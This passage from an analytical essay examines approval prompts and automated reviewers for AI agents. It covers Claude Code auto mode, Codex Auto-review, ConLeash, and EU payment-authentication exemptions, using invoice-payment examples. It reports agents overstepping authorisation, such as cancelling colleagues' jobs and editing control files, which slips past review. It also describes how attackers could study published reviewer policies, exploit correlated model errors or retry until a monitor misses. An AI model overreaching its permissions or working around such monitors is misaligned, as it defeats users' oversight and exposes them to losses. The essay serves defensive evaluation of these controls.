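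Standing rules should save more time over a longer period. The prompts took about 98 seconds per person, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for setting the rules. A second day like the first would not need that setup, so it would save about 44 seconds compared with approving every action. But if people approved as much on the second day, they would accept another 1.4 unrequested actions.

### Reusing an approval within limits

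Yan suggests that a program could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. For example, after several approvals of messages to one person, it could offer to allow all messages to that person while still asking about everyone else. ConLeash, a permission system described in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), does something similar after a single approval.

Many products let the user choose "always allow" for a tool, which permits anything the tool can do. ConLeash instead describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it, such as reading, writing or deleting. When the user approves a call, they can also approve a range of similar calls. A later call runs without a prompt only if it falls within that range in all four respects.

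Suppose an agent asks to search the folder `/project/sales/` for a price list. The user can allow only this search or any search in that folder. With the wider option, the agent can search the folder again without asking, but it must ask before searching the whole home directory. The user can also state a limit in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash converts this into a rule that no later approval can override.

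In a study with 16 people, 41.9% of the agent's calls ran without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Participants gave a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people will decide in advance if the choice is narrow enough. The participants in Yan's trial had no such option and mostly chose "ask".

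Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, while a permanent approval for the tool would have flagged none. They labelled the calls using their own definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash. When ConLeash flags a call, it only asks the user, who may approve it without reading. The 278 prompts come to between five and six per session.

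The system also slows the agent down, because a language model takes 4.69 seconds to translate each call into the four-part description unless the program has stored the answer from an earlier call. At about 29 calls per session, that adds more than two minutes. Ordinary code then checks the description against the approved ranges in 8.2 milliseconds, but a translation mistake can still let the wrong call through. The rule language can't express time limits such as "allow this for today". Of the 48 limits that participants wrote, ConLeash failed to enforce 3 that were too vague, including "don't touch my photos".

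Like a reference monitor's policy, a reused approval can't stop an attack that stays within its limits. If the user lets the invoice assistant pay the window cleaner up to $50 a month, a forged $45 bill in the window cleaner's name will go through as long as the money goes to the usual account. That loss is small and probably recoverable, so having fewer prompts may well be worth the risk. An approval to pay any existing supplier any amount would avoid more prompts but be much harder to justify.

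### A precedent in payment law

European payment law has balanced interruptions against fraud losses for years. *Strong customer authentication* requires payers to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code on their phone. This reduces fraud but slows down honest customers, so Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets banks and other payment providers skip it for some payments.

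One exemption depends on the provider's fraud rate, which the regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. Recovered money still counts as fraud, and the figures must be audited. A lower fraud rate lets a provider skip authentication for larger payments, as Consult Hyperion (2017) noted of the draft rules. The maximum amounts are €100, €250 and €500, according to a question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), and the permitted fraud rate differs with the amount and the type of payment, according to the EBA's answer to another question. The provider must also analyse each payment in real time, and can't use the exemption if it finds signs such as abnormal spending.

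This is close to a limit on *qL*. If a provider loses 0.05% of the value of its payments to fraud, a typical €250 payment has an expected loss of 12.5 cents. Someone decided that roughly this kind of loss was acceptable in return for a faster checkout. A separate exemption covers payments of up to €30, as long as earlier ones haven't exceeded €100 in total. The €100 limit works like the invoice assistant's spending cap.

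A new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive are due to replace the directive behind the present rules, and the European Commission's proposal included changes to strong authentication, according to Linklaters. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reported on 2 November that the Council of the EU had adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but that Parliament still had to vote and neither was law. Clifford Chance (2026), assuming publication by early summer 2026, expected most of the new rules to apply in the first half of 2028, 21 months after entering into force. That publication date has passed, so autumn 2028 now looks like the earliest date for the new rules to apply. The exemptions in the 2018 regulation remain in use until then.

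The comparison with agents fails in several ways. Authentication checks whether the right person is paying, and a thief with a stolen card number usually can't produce the second proof. An agent works from the user's own account, so its user can pass any identity check while approving a payment to a criminal. A threshold is also easy to set for payments because they have amounts, but an email that leaks a contract has none. Finally, a 90-day average reacts slowly. According to Consult Hyperion's commentary on the draft, a provider loses the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the permitted rate, but an attacker with a new injection that works on a popular agent could do most of the damage in an afternoon.

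Payment providers and agent makers also differ in whether they bear their customers' losses. Under the new EU rules, payment providers without robust fraud prevention will have to cover their customers' losses in full, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. This gives providers a reason not to skip too many checks. An agent's maker, however, can remove prompts to please its customers without paying for the thefts that follow.

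The most useful idea to borrow is that a product must have a measured safety record before it may interrupt users less often, and that it can lose this permission later. A single user makes too few payments to produce that record. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments is a theft would take about 30,000 payments without one, or thirty years for an assistant that makes 1,000 a year. A maker with a thousand such customers would have that many payments in under two weeks, but they would provide little evidence about an attack that nobody had tried yet.

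## Can a second model do the reviewing?

An automated reviewer takes none of the user's time and, in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, didn't get worse as sessions went on. Its value therefore depends mainly on which bad actions it misses and which legitimate ones it blocks.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these steps:

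1. The program applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command, because they would bypass the review.
2. Routine actions run without review. These are mostly read-only actions, such as searching files, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected files.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.
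4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

An unattended run has no user to ask. At launch, the program ended the run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and keeps working.

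Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second reasons about it before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results or the agent's explanations. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

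The drawback is that the classifier often can't identify the source of a detail. If the invoice assistant proposed a payment, the classifier couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier's records or from an attacker's email.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to upload code until they have checked it. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit. But the limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a shared branch of code, because the user hasn't named the branch.

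### Auto-review and browser agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user reviews these requests by default, but a second agent does so when Auto-review is turned on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that this agent usually receives the conversation and the relevant tool outputs, and can look up missing information. OpenAI says it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's turn.

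*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, but the sandbox had already made review unnecessary for 93% of the actions.

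Because Auto-review receives tool outputs, it could compare an account number with the supplier's earlier invoices. But an attacker may have written some of those outputs. Auto mode withholds tool outputs from its reviewer to keep the attacker's text out, so the reviewer also lacks the information it would need for that comparison.

For browser agents, both companies use the website as a boundary. Codex's requests to visit a new site can go to Auto-review, but its requests to operate an app on the user's computer still go to the user. In auto mode, Anthropic's browser agent can open a site that the user has named, but by default the classifier blocks actions that could send page content or login details to a different site. Checking only the site can't protect a bank account, because a legitimate payment and a theft both happen on the bank's site.

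### What the error rates measure

Anthropic has published error rates for five sets of actions. The first three come from the launch of auto mode and the last two from August 2026.

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Overreach from real sessions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
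| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | Not given | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |

The 0.4% is a share of ordinary actions and the other figures are shares of bad ones, so combining them into a single error rate requires knowing how common bad actions are. The miss rates also differ because the commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real cases were harder because the agent was trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

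The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, since it includes only overreach that an employee refused or that someone flagged later.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of these attacks, the new version missed just under 8%. The published miss rate of 7% also covers the attacks Apollo had shared, so it slightly understates the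 miss rate on unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI's figures are similar. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overreach and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, such as the theft of secrets. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, it missed 9.8% of the injections, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of those misses weren't serious enough to block. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This tests whether it would annoy users, but it isn't good evidence of accuracy, since people approve nearly everything.

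The right balance between missing bad actions and blocking good ones depends on the size of the possible loss. In Anthropic's launch tests, the fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overreach and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the second stage added, the system missed 17% but wrongly blocked only 0.4%. For the invoice payments, where 1 in 10,000 is bad, adding the second stage saves about 40 cents of useful work per payment but lets more thefts through, so it is worth doing only if a theft costs less than about $39,000.

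### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm (at least 7 on the ten-point scale described earlier) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

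These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This happens whenever the systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

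Auto-mode sessions might well be flagged more often, because they run longer and give the agent more chances to do something suspicious. If a blocked attempt can also trigger a flag, the denominator for auto mode would include many harmless sessions. But longer sessions also get more work done, so a count of harmful sessions could make auto mode look worse than it is. Users may also keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual figure however well they reviewed. Anthropic could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and the share it flagged.

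### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test in April 2026 than in Anthropic's own tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches of code. Many requests didn't specify exactly what to change. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when some of the matching jobs belonged to a colleague. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

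The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and most of them went beyond the answer key.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits it didn't review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits got through because auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can check and reverse them with version control. In the test, however, some of those files controlled the jobs and services, so an edit could delete someone else's data. The agent often edited a file because the usual command was missing, and it wasn't trying to evade review.

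Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. But the test suggests that the classifier responded more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. In high-impact settings, auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorised actions but only 25.3% of unauthorised ones, counting the edits it never reviewed.

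Anthropic has changed the product considerably since then. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it receives more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. The list of blocked actions is much longer and includes one of the problems from the test, changes to a shared computing cluster beyond what the user named. The classifier is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the classifier.

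*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November rerun of the same 128 tasks with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 (93%), and the reviewer in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 28 of 35 (80%). The 54% can be compared with the earlier 70.3% because both exclude unreviewed edits, but with only 24 actions the improvement could be due to chance. The newer version of Claude Code did attempt far fewer unauthorised actions.

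Most of these misses happened because the reviewer had no way to know the rule that the action broke. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating for example that the agent could delete only files that belonged to the user and to a certain project. They submitted the same actions to the reviewers again, with and without the sentence.

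| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewing models didn't help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the program treats as a block. In a separate set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

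Stating the limits helped the agents more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an unauthorised action. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be. But the invoice assistant's user could easily write "pay only suppliers I have paid before, and nothing above $2,000", and that would probably help more than a better reviewing model. The same limits should also be in a reference monitor, where an attacker's email can't change them.

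### The invoice payment again

Suppose an automated reviewer catches 89% of bad payments, wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones and costs almost nothing. As before, 1 payment in 10,000 is bad and each legitimate one saves $5 of work. The last row uses the overall rates from the April stress test instead.

| Response | Value per payment, $20,000 loss | Value per payment, $200,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
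| Allow without review | $3.00 | −$15.00 |
| Ask the good human reviewer | $4.20 | $2.40 |
| Automated reviewer, 89% caught | $4.76 | $2.78 |
| Automated reviewer, 19% caught | $2.39 | −$12.19 |

At the better rates, the automated reviewer beats even the good human reviewer, mainly because it saves the 50 cents of human time. It is better than allowing or blocking every payment for any loss between about $225 and $453,000. At the stress-test rates, it is worse than no reviewer for the smaller loss, because it blocks a fifth of legitimate payments. For the larger loss, it is worse than blocking every payment.

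The 89% and the 0.4% come from different tests, and neither test involved payments. A company shouldn't rely on the third row until it has tested the reviewer on its own invoices, including some forged ones. Anthropic itself says that someone who approves every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode.

### When both models make the same mistake

A second model adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Claude Code uses one Claude model to check another, and in the November test Qwen Code used the same model to act and to review.

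A second model may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as graders, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on the same factual claims. Their errors had a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but didn't eliminate the shared errors.

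To see what this could do to a reviewer, suppose an attack fools the agent with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *b*. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the chance that it fools both is

*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With *a* at 10%, *b* at 11% and no correlation, 1.1% of attacks fool both the agent and the reviewer. With a correlation of 0.25, 3.4% do, and the reviewer catches 66% of the attacks that have fooled the agent instead of 89%. The review is still worth $4.29 for the $20,000 payment, but for the $200,000 payment it loses $1.91, and blocking is better.

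The 0.25 correlation comes from judging factual claims, so the correlation for hijacked payments could be much higher or lower. Auto mode probably reduces the correlation by hiding the text that fooled the agent from the reviewer. Hiding that text can't help when the proposed action looks legitimate by itself, like a payment of a plausible amount to an unfamiliar supplier.

The 17% miss rate includes this effect, because Claude attempted those 52 actions in real sessions. The 11% and 7% figures don't include it, because people or programs wrote the dangerous actions and inserted them. That is a reason to give the 17% extra weight despite the small sample.

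### Attackers who study the reviewer

Anthropic ships the same core instructions for the classifier to every user, and OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy. An attacker can install either product and practise on it. Publication also lets outside researchers find weaknesses, but a fix has to reach users before an attacker exploits them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user hadn't approved, and they don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to give firm guarantees.

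The published rates are weak evidence of how a reviewer would perform against attackers who adapt. Apollo's second test used attacks that were new to Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't report giving anyone the chance to practise against the strengthened classifier. Yang and colleagues didn't test attackers. When researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, as described earlier, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A fixed reviewer's miss rate will therefore probably rise once criminals have a reason to study the reviewer.

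Repeated attempts raise the risk too, because the reviewer's decisions vary. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds with the original requests. A reviewer that misses 7% of bad actions, independently each time, would let through at least one of three attempts about 20% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 77%. The limit of three blocks in a row therefore protects much more than the limit of 20 per session. For payments, a single block should send the matter to a person.

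### Delegating more

People who trust a reviewer may give the agent more to do. Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Hyrax reports in a blog post that, in Anthropic's data, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that its business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first.

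An inattentive user who switches to a model reviewer is unlikely to lose the benefit by delegating more work of the same kind. Replacing a person who misses 86.4% of bad actions with a reviewer that misses 11% cuts the loss per bad action to about an eighth, so the user would have to delegate almost eight times as much to bring total losses back to their old level. Someone who used to catch 90% of bad actions gets no such reduction, so any extra delegation adds to their losses. Delegating more $20,000 payments can still be sensible even if total losses rise, because each extra payment is worth $4.76 on average.

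Delegating larger payments is more dangerous. A user who has seen the reviewer handle small bills for a year might raise the assistant's limit to $500,000. At the same error rates, each payment that exposes the company to a loss of that size has an expected value of −$0.52, so the user should pay such bills by hand. A year without a theft would hardly help them decide, because if 1 in 10,000 payments is an attempted theft, there is about a 90% chance that a year of 1,000 payments would include none.

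## How much interruption do users accept, and how much risk?

Anyone who turns off an approval prompt accepts some risk in return for fewer interruptions. Several makers of agents have published figures on these choices. If users understood the risk and bore the losses themselves, the figures would show roughly how much risk users accept to save a minute of attention.

### What users of coding agents do

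Anthropic published the most detailed figures in its August announcement about auto mode. The data on permission rules date from June, when users still had to approve most of the program's actions unless they had changed the settings.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users rejected | 3% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
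| Users who had ever bypassed prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 1 proposed action in 10,000 serves an attacker, a reviewer who refused only those actions would approve 99.99%. Anthropic thinks many users approve actions reflexively, but the plan figures discussed earlier only partly support this. Anthropic's earlier article *How we contain Claude across products* gave an approval rate of about 93%. The rise to 97% may reflect better proposals or a different mix of prompts as much as less careful review.

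The permission rules users write are stronger evidence that they want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command run through a general-purpose program such as Python. A rule allowing any Python command is almost as broad as one allowing any shell command, since a Python program can delete files or send data out. It is unclear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are of all active users, 48% had given the agent nearly unlimited permission. If they are only of those who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had.

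The 62% includes both people who bypassed all prompts and people who chose "don't ask again", which may cover only one kind of command. It also includes people who did either just once. The 25% is a better measure of regular behaviour, but a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Some of the sessions may also have run in a sealed container with little to damage, such as the one Anthropic supplies so that Claude Code can run unattended.

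Other makers have published less. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One user's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with protections turned off. OpenAI gives no corresponding percentages for its customers.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports data from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's automated reviewer, Auto-review, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats that use it have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Because Auto-review is the default for new Cursor users, the 7% doesn't show how often users would choose to be interrupted.

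### How behaviour changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

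Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to tell whether they changed with experience or were different to begin with.

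Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its payments in advance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who notices a coding mistake can usually have the agent fix it, but a hijacked agent can send a payment before anyone reacts.

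Most of this evidence comes from work in which mistakes are easy to reverse. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled from its public API, and only 0.8% of the sampled calls appeared irreversible. Someone who lets an agent edit code freely might still want to approve every bank transfer.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from companies that buy Jellyfish's analytics software. It counts a turn as low-supervision if the user is active for at most 30% of it. By that measure, 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the very longest had low supervision. But the measure almost guarantees that pattern, because two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn and only 2% of a 100-minute one, even if the user is equally attentive during both.

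### The choices that products offer

A user's choice of setting shows only which of the available options they prefer. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found few options between frequent prompts and a model whose decisions users could hardly control.

| Agent | Control available to the user |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for every action that needs permission, with no way to grant it in advance |
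| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for the remote browser |
| Claude chatbot | Three settings per permission, but a model sometimes approves actions under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Frequent prompts, with no way in the app to withdraw access to a folder |
| Codex | Prompts by default, or Auto-review for every tool in the session |

A Codex user couldn't, for example, have a model review file searches while approving outgoing emails personally. Of the 21 research proposals in the same survey, over half reduced the work of setting permissions, but only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

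Cursor users have complained about a similar gap. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a post on the company's forum, a user called approving every action "too annoying" and running everything "unsafe". The only other option combined a sandbox with a list of permitted commands. The user wanted the list alone, because the sandbox made too many commands fail.

A user who would prefer to answer five prompts a day may well choose none if the only other option is a hundred. In the product maker's data, that user will look the same as one who wants no prompts.

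In October, after the review, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. This reduces prompts for many more people by having a model review the agent's actions instead, but it doesn't add the kind of intermediate choice that Michael and Roesner found missing.

### What people say they want

Researchers can use surveys to study options that no product offers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues analysed answers from 203 people in the US who helped to train an imaginary personal assistant. The scenario was set in 2049, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing personal data with apps. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or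 never share it.

On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of items and "never" for 10.7%, and wanted the assistant to ask again next time for the remaining 55.5%. For financial data, "always" fell to 22.2% and "never" rose to 16.9%, leaving about 61% for which they wanted to be asked again. For entertainment, "always" rose to 55.6%.

These answers suggest far more willingness to be interrupted than the Claude Code settings do. But participants who chose "ask me next time" never had to deal with the later prompts. The questions also concerned private data, while most Claude Code prompts concern programming. The two results are therefore compatible, since people may sincerely want an agent to ask and still turn off its prompts after the fiftieth one.

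Participants also shared data that the assistant didn't need. They shared an unneeded item about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Misunderstanding therefore explains only some of the oversharing.

Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which could spare users many prompts. But a model trained on people's past choices will also learn to overshare. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that a program shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

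Business users also say control matters to them. In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), 22 people in software and data jobs ranked eight principles for working with agents. They put human control first and reliability, safety and robustness second. The ranking doesn't show how much delay they would accept to keep that control.

Paimann and colleagues later ran a *conjoint experiment* with 107 people, in which researchers randomly vary the features of several options and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. This method could measure how much interruption users would accept to reduce risk. Suppose one agent asks five questions a day and has a 1% yearly chance of losing $5,000 to theft, while another asks 20 a day and has a 0.5% chance. At 7.5 cents of reading time per question, the safer agent costs an extra $281 over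 250 working days and reduces the expected loss by $25. Someone who chose it would be acting as if the theft cost at least $56,000. No 2026 survey of agent users seems to have put a dollar value on risk or delay in this way.

### Does this behaviour reveal a tolerance for breaches?

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. Under the earlier rule, a prompt is worth answering when *qdL* > *c*, if we ignore wrongly blocked actions. A user who turns the prompt off may therefore believe that *qL*, the expected loss per action, is less than *c*/*d*.

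Suppose interruption and reading together cost 57.5 cents per prompt, as before. A user who expects to catch 90% of bad actions would turn prompts off if the expected loss were below about 64 cents. For a user who expects to catch only 13.6%, the threshold would be $4.23. If that second user bears only a quarter of any loss, the threshold for the total expected loss rises to nearly $17. Hardly any users know the chance of an attack, but even those who do can choose the same setting with very different tolerances for risk.

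There are also several other explanations for the behaviour.

People often keep the default setting. That can't explain the 25% of sessions that started with prompts off, because those users had to change the default. But auto mode is now the default, so its use is much weaker evidence of what people want.

Cursor's design can put users in a setting they didn't mean to choose. In *Run mode not respected*, a forum user complained that a pre-ticked box on the approval prompt switched the whole program to Auto-review. The company agreed that this wasn't clear enough on consent. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the company defended the design as safer for most people who use a list of permitted commands, because they "simply click Run on every command". Even if that's true, the number of people in Auto-review would be poor evidence of what they prefer.

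**Ignorance of the risk.** Trębacz and colleagues give lack of expertise as one reason people approve commands they don't fully understand. If it were the main reason, experienced users should be more cautious, but in Claude Code they approve more automatically. In the survey of developers described earlier, those who had heard of security problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without a close look. However, experience mostly teaches people about the agent's ordinary mistakes, such as breaking a test, so experienced users may still not know how often strangers try to hijack it.

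A history of sessions without a serious breach is weak evidence of safety, although it will probably feel reassuring. If 1 session in 10,000 led to a serious breach, about 93% of people would complete 750 sessions without one. At ten times that rate, 47% still would. Willison predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals.

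Seeing an agent make mistakes seems to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' study, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once when the assistant requested only necessary data. The figure rose to 79% when it also requested unneeded data, even though there were only a third as many questions of this kind.

**Losses that fall on others.** Employees deal with the prompts, while their employers bear most of the losses. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers who use auto mode for most of their work but make exceptions for actions that could affect others. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks every action that touches live systems,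 and said that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens".

All three customers return to manual review when a mistake would embarrass them in front of colleagues or could be traced to them. This fits the view that people review more carefully when they expect to be held responsible for the result. But Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, and nobody has tested whether making users pay for losses changes their settings.

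None of these explanations accounts for all the behaviour, but together they make it a poor measure of risk tolerance. The behaviour shows that many people won't answer as many prompts as these products display, but not that they would accept a breach, or that an employer or customer who bears the loss would agree with their choice.

### When ignoring security advice is rational

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but only a few of them would ever have been victims. Herley gave the example of an attack that affects 1% of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second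 a day to follow therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

A single nine-second approval prompt a day would take about nine times as long as such an attack justifies. If the attack instead costs each victim $20,000, the average loss per user is $200 a year, or 55 cents a day. At 7.5 cents to read each prompt, a user who catches 90% of attacks could answer six prompts a day before the cost exceeded the benefit, while one who catches 13.6% could barely justify one.

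Herley's argument therefore supports ignoring frequent prompts about small risks, but it has limits here. It needs an estimate of how often people become victims, and none exists for users of agents. Like the expected-value rule, it compares averages, so it doesn't suit a small business well. And if most users stop checking payments, criminals will try to hijack their agents more often.

The "externalities" in Herley's title are costs that fall on other people. Banks often refund victims of fraud, so a customer can be right to ignore advice that mainly saves the bank money. When an agent is hijacked, the loss may fall on an employer, a client or a stranger, so ignoring a prompt can be rational for the user and still wrong overall.

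The argument also applies only to protections that keep taking up the user's time. A spending cap or a list of permitted payees takes a few minutes to set up and then works without further attention. So a user who reasonably refuses to answer forty prompts a day still has no good excuse for giving the agent access to their savings.

### What the extra output is worth

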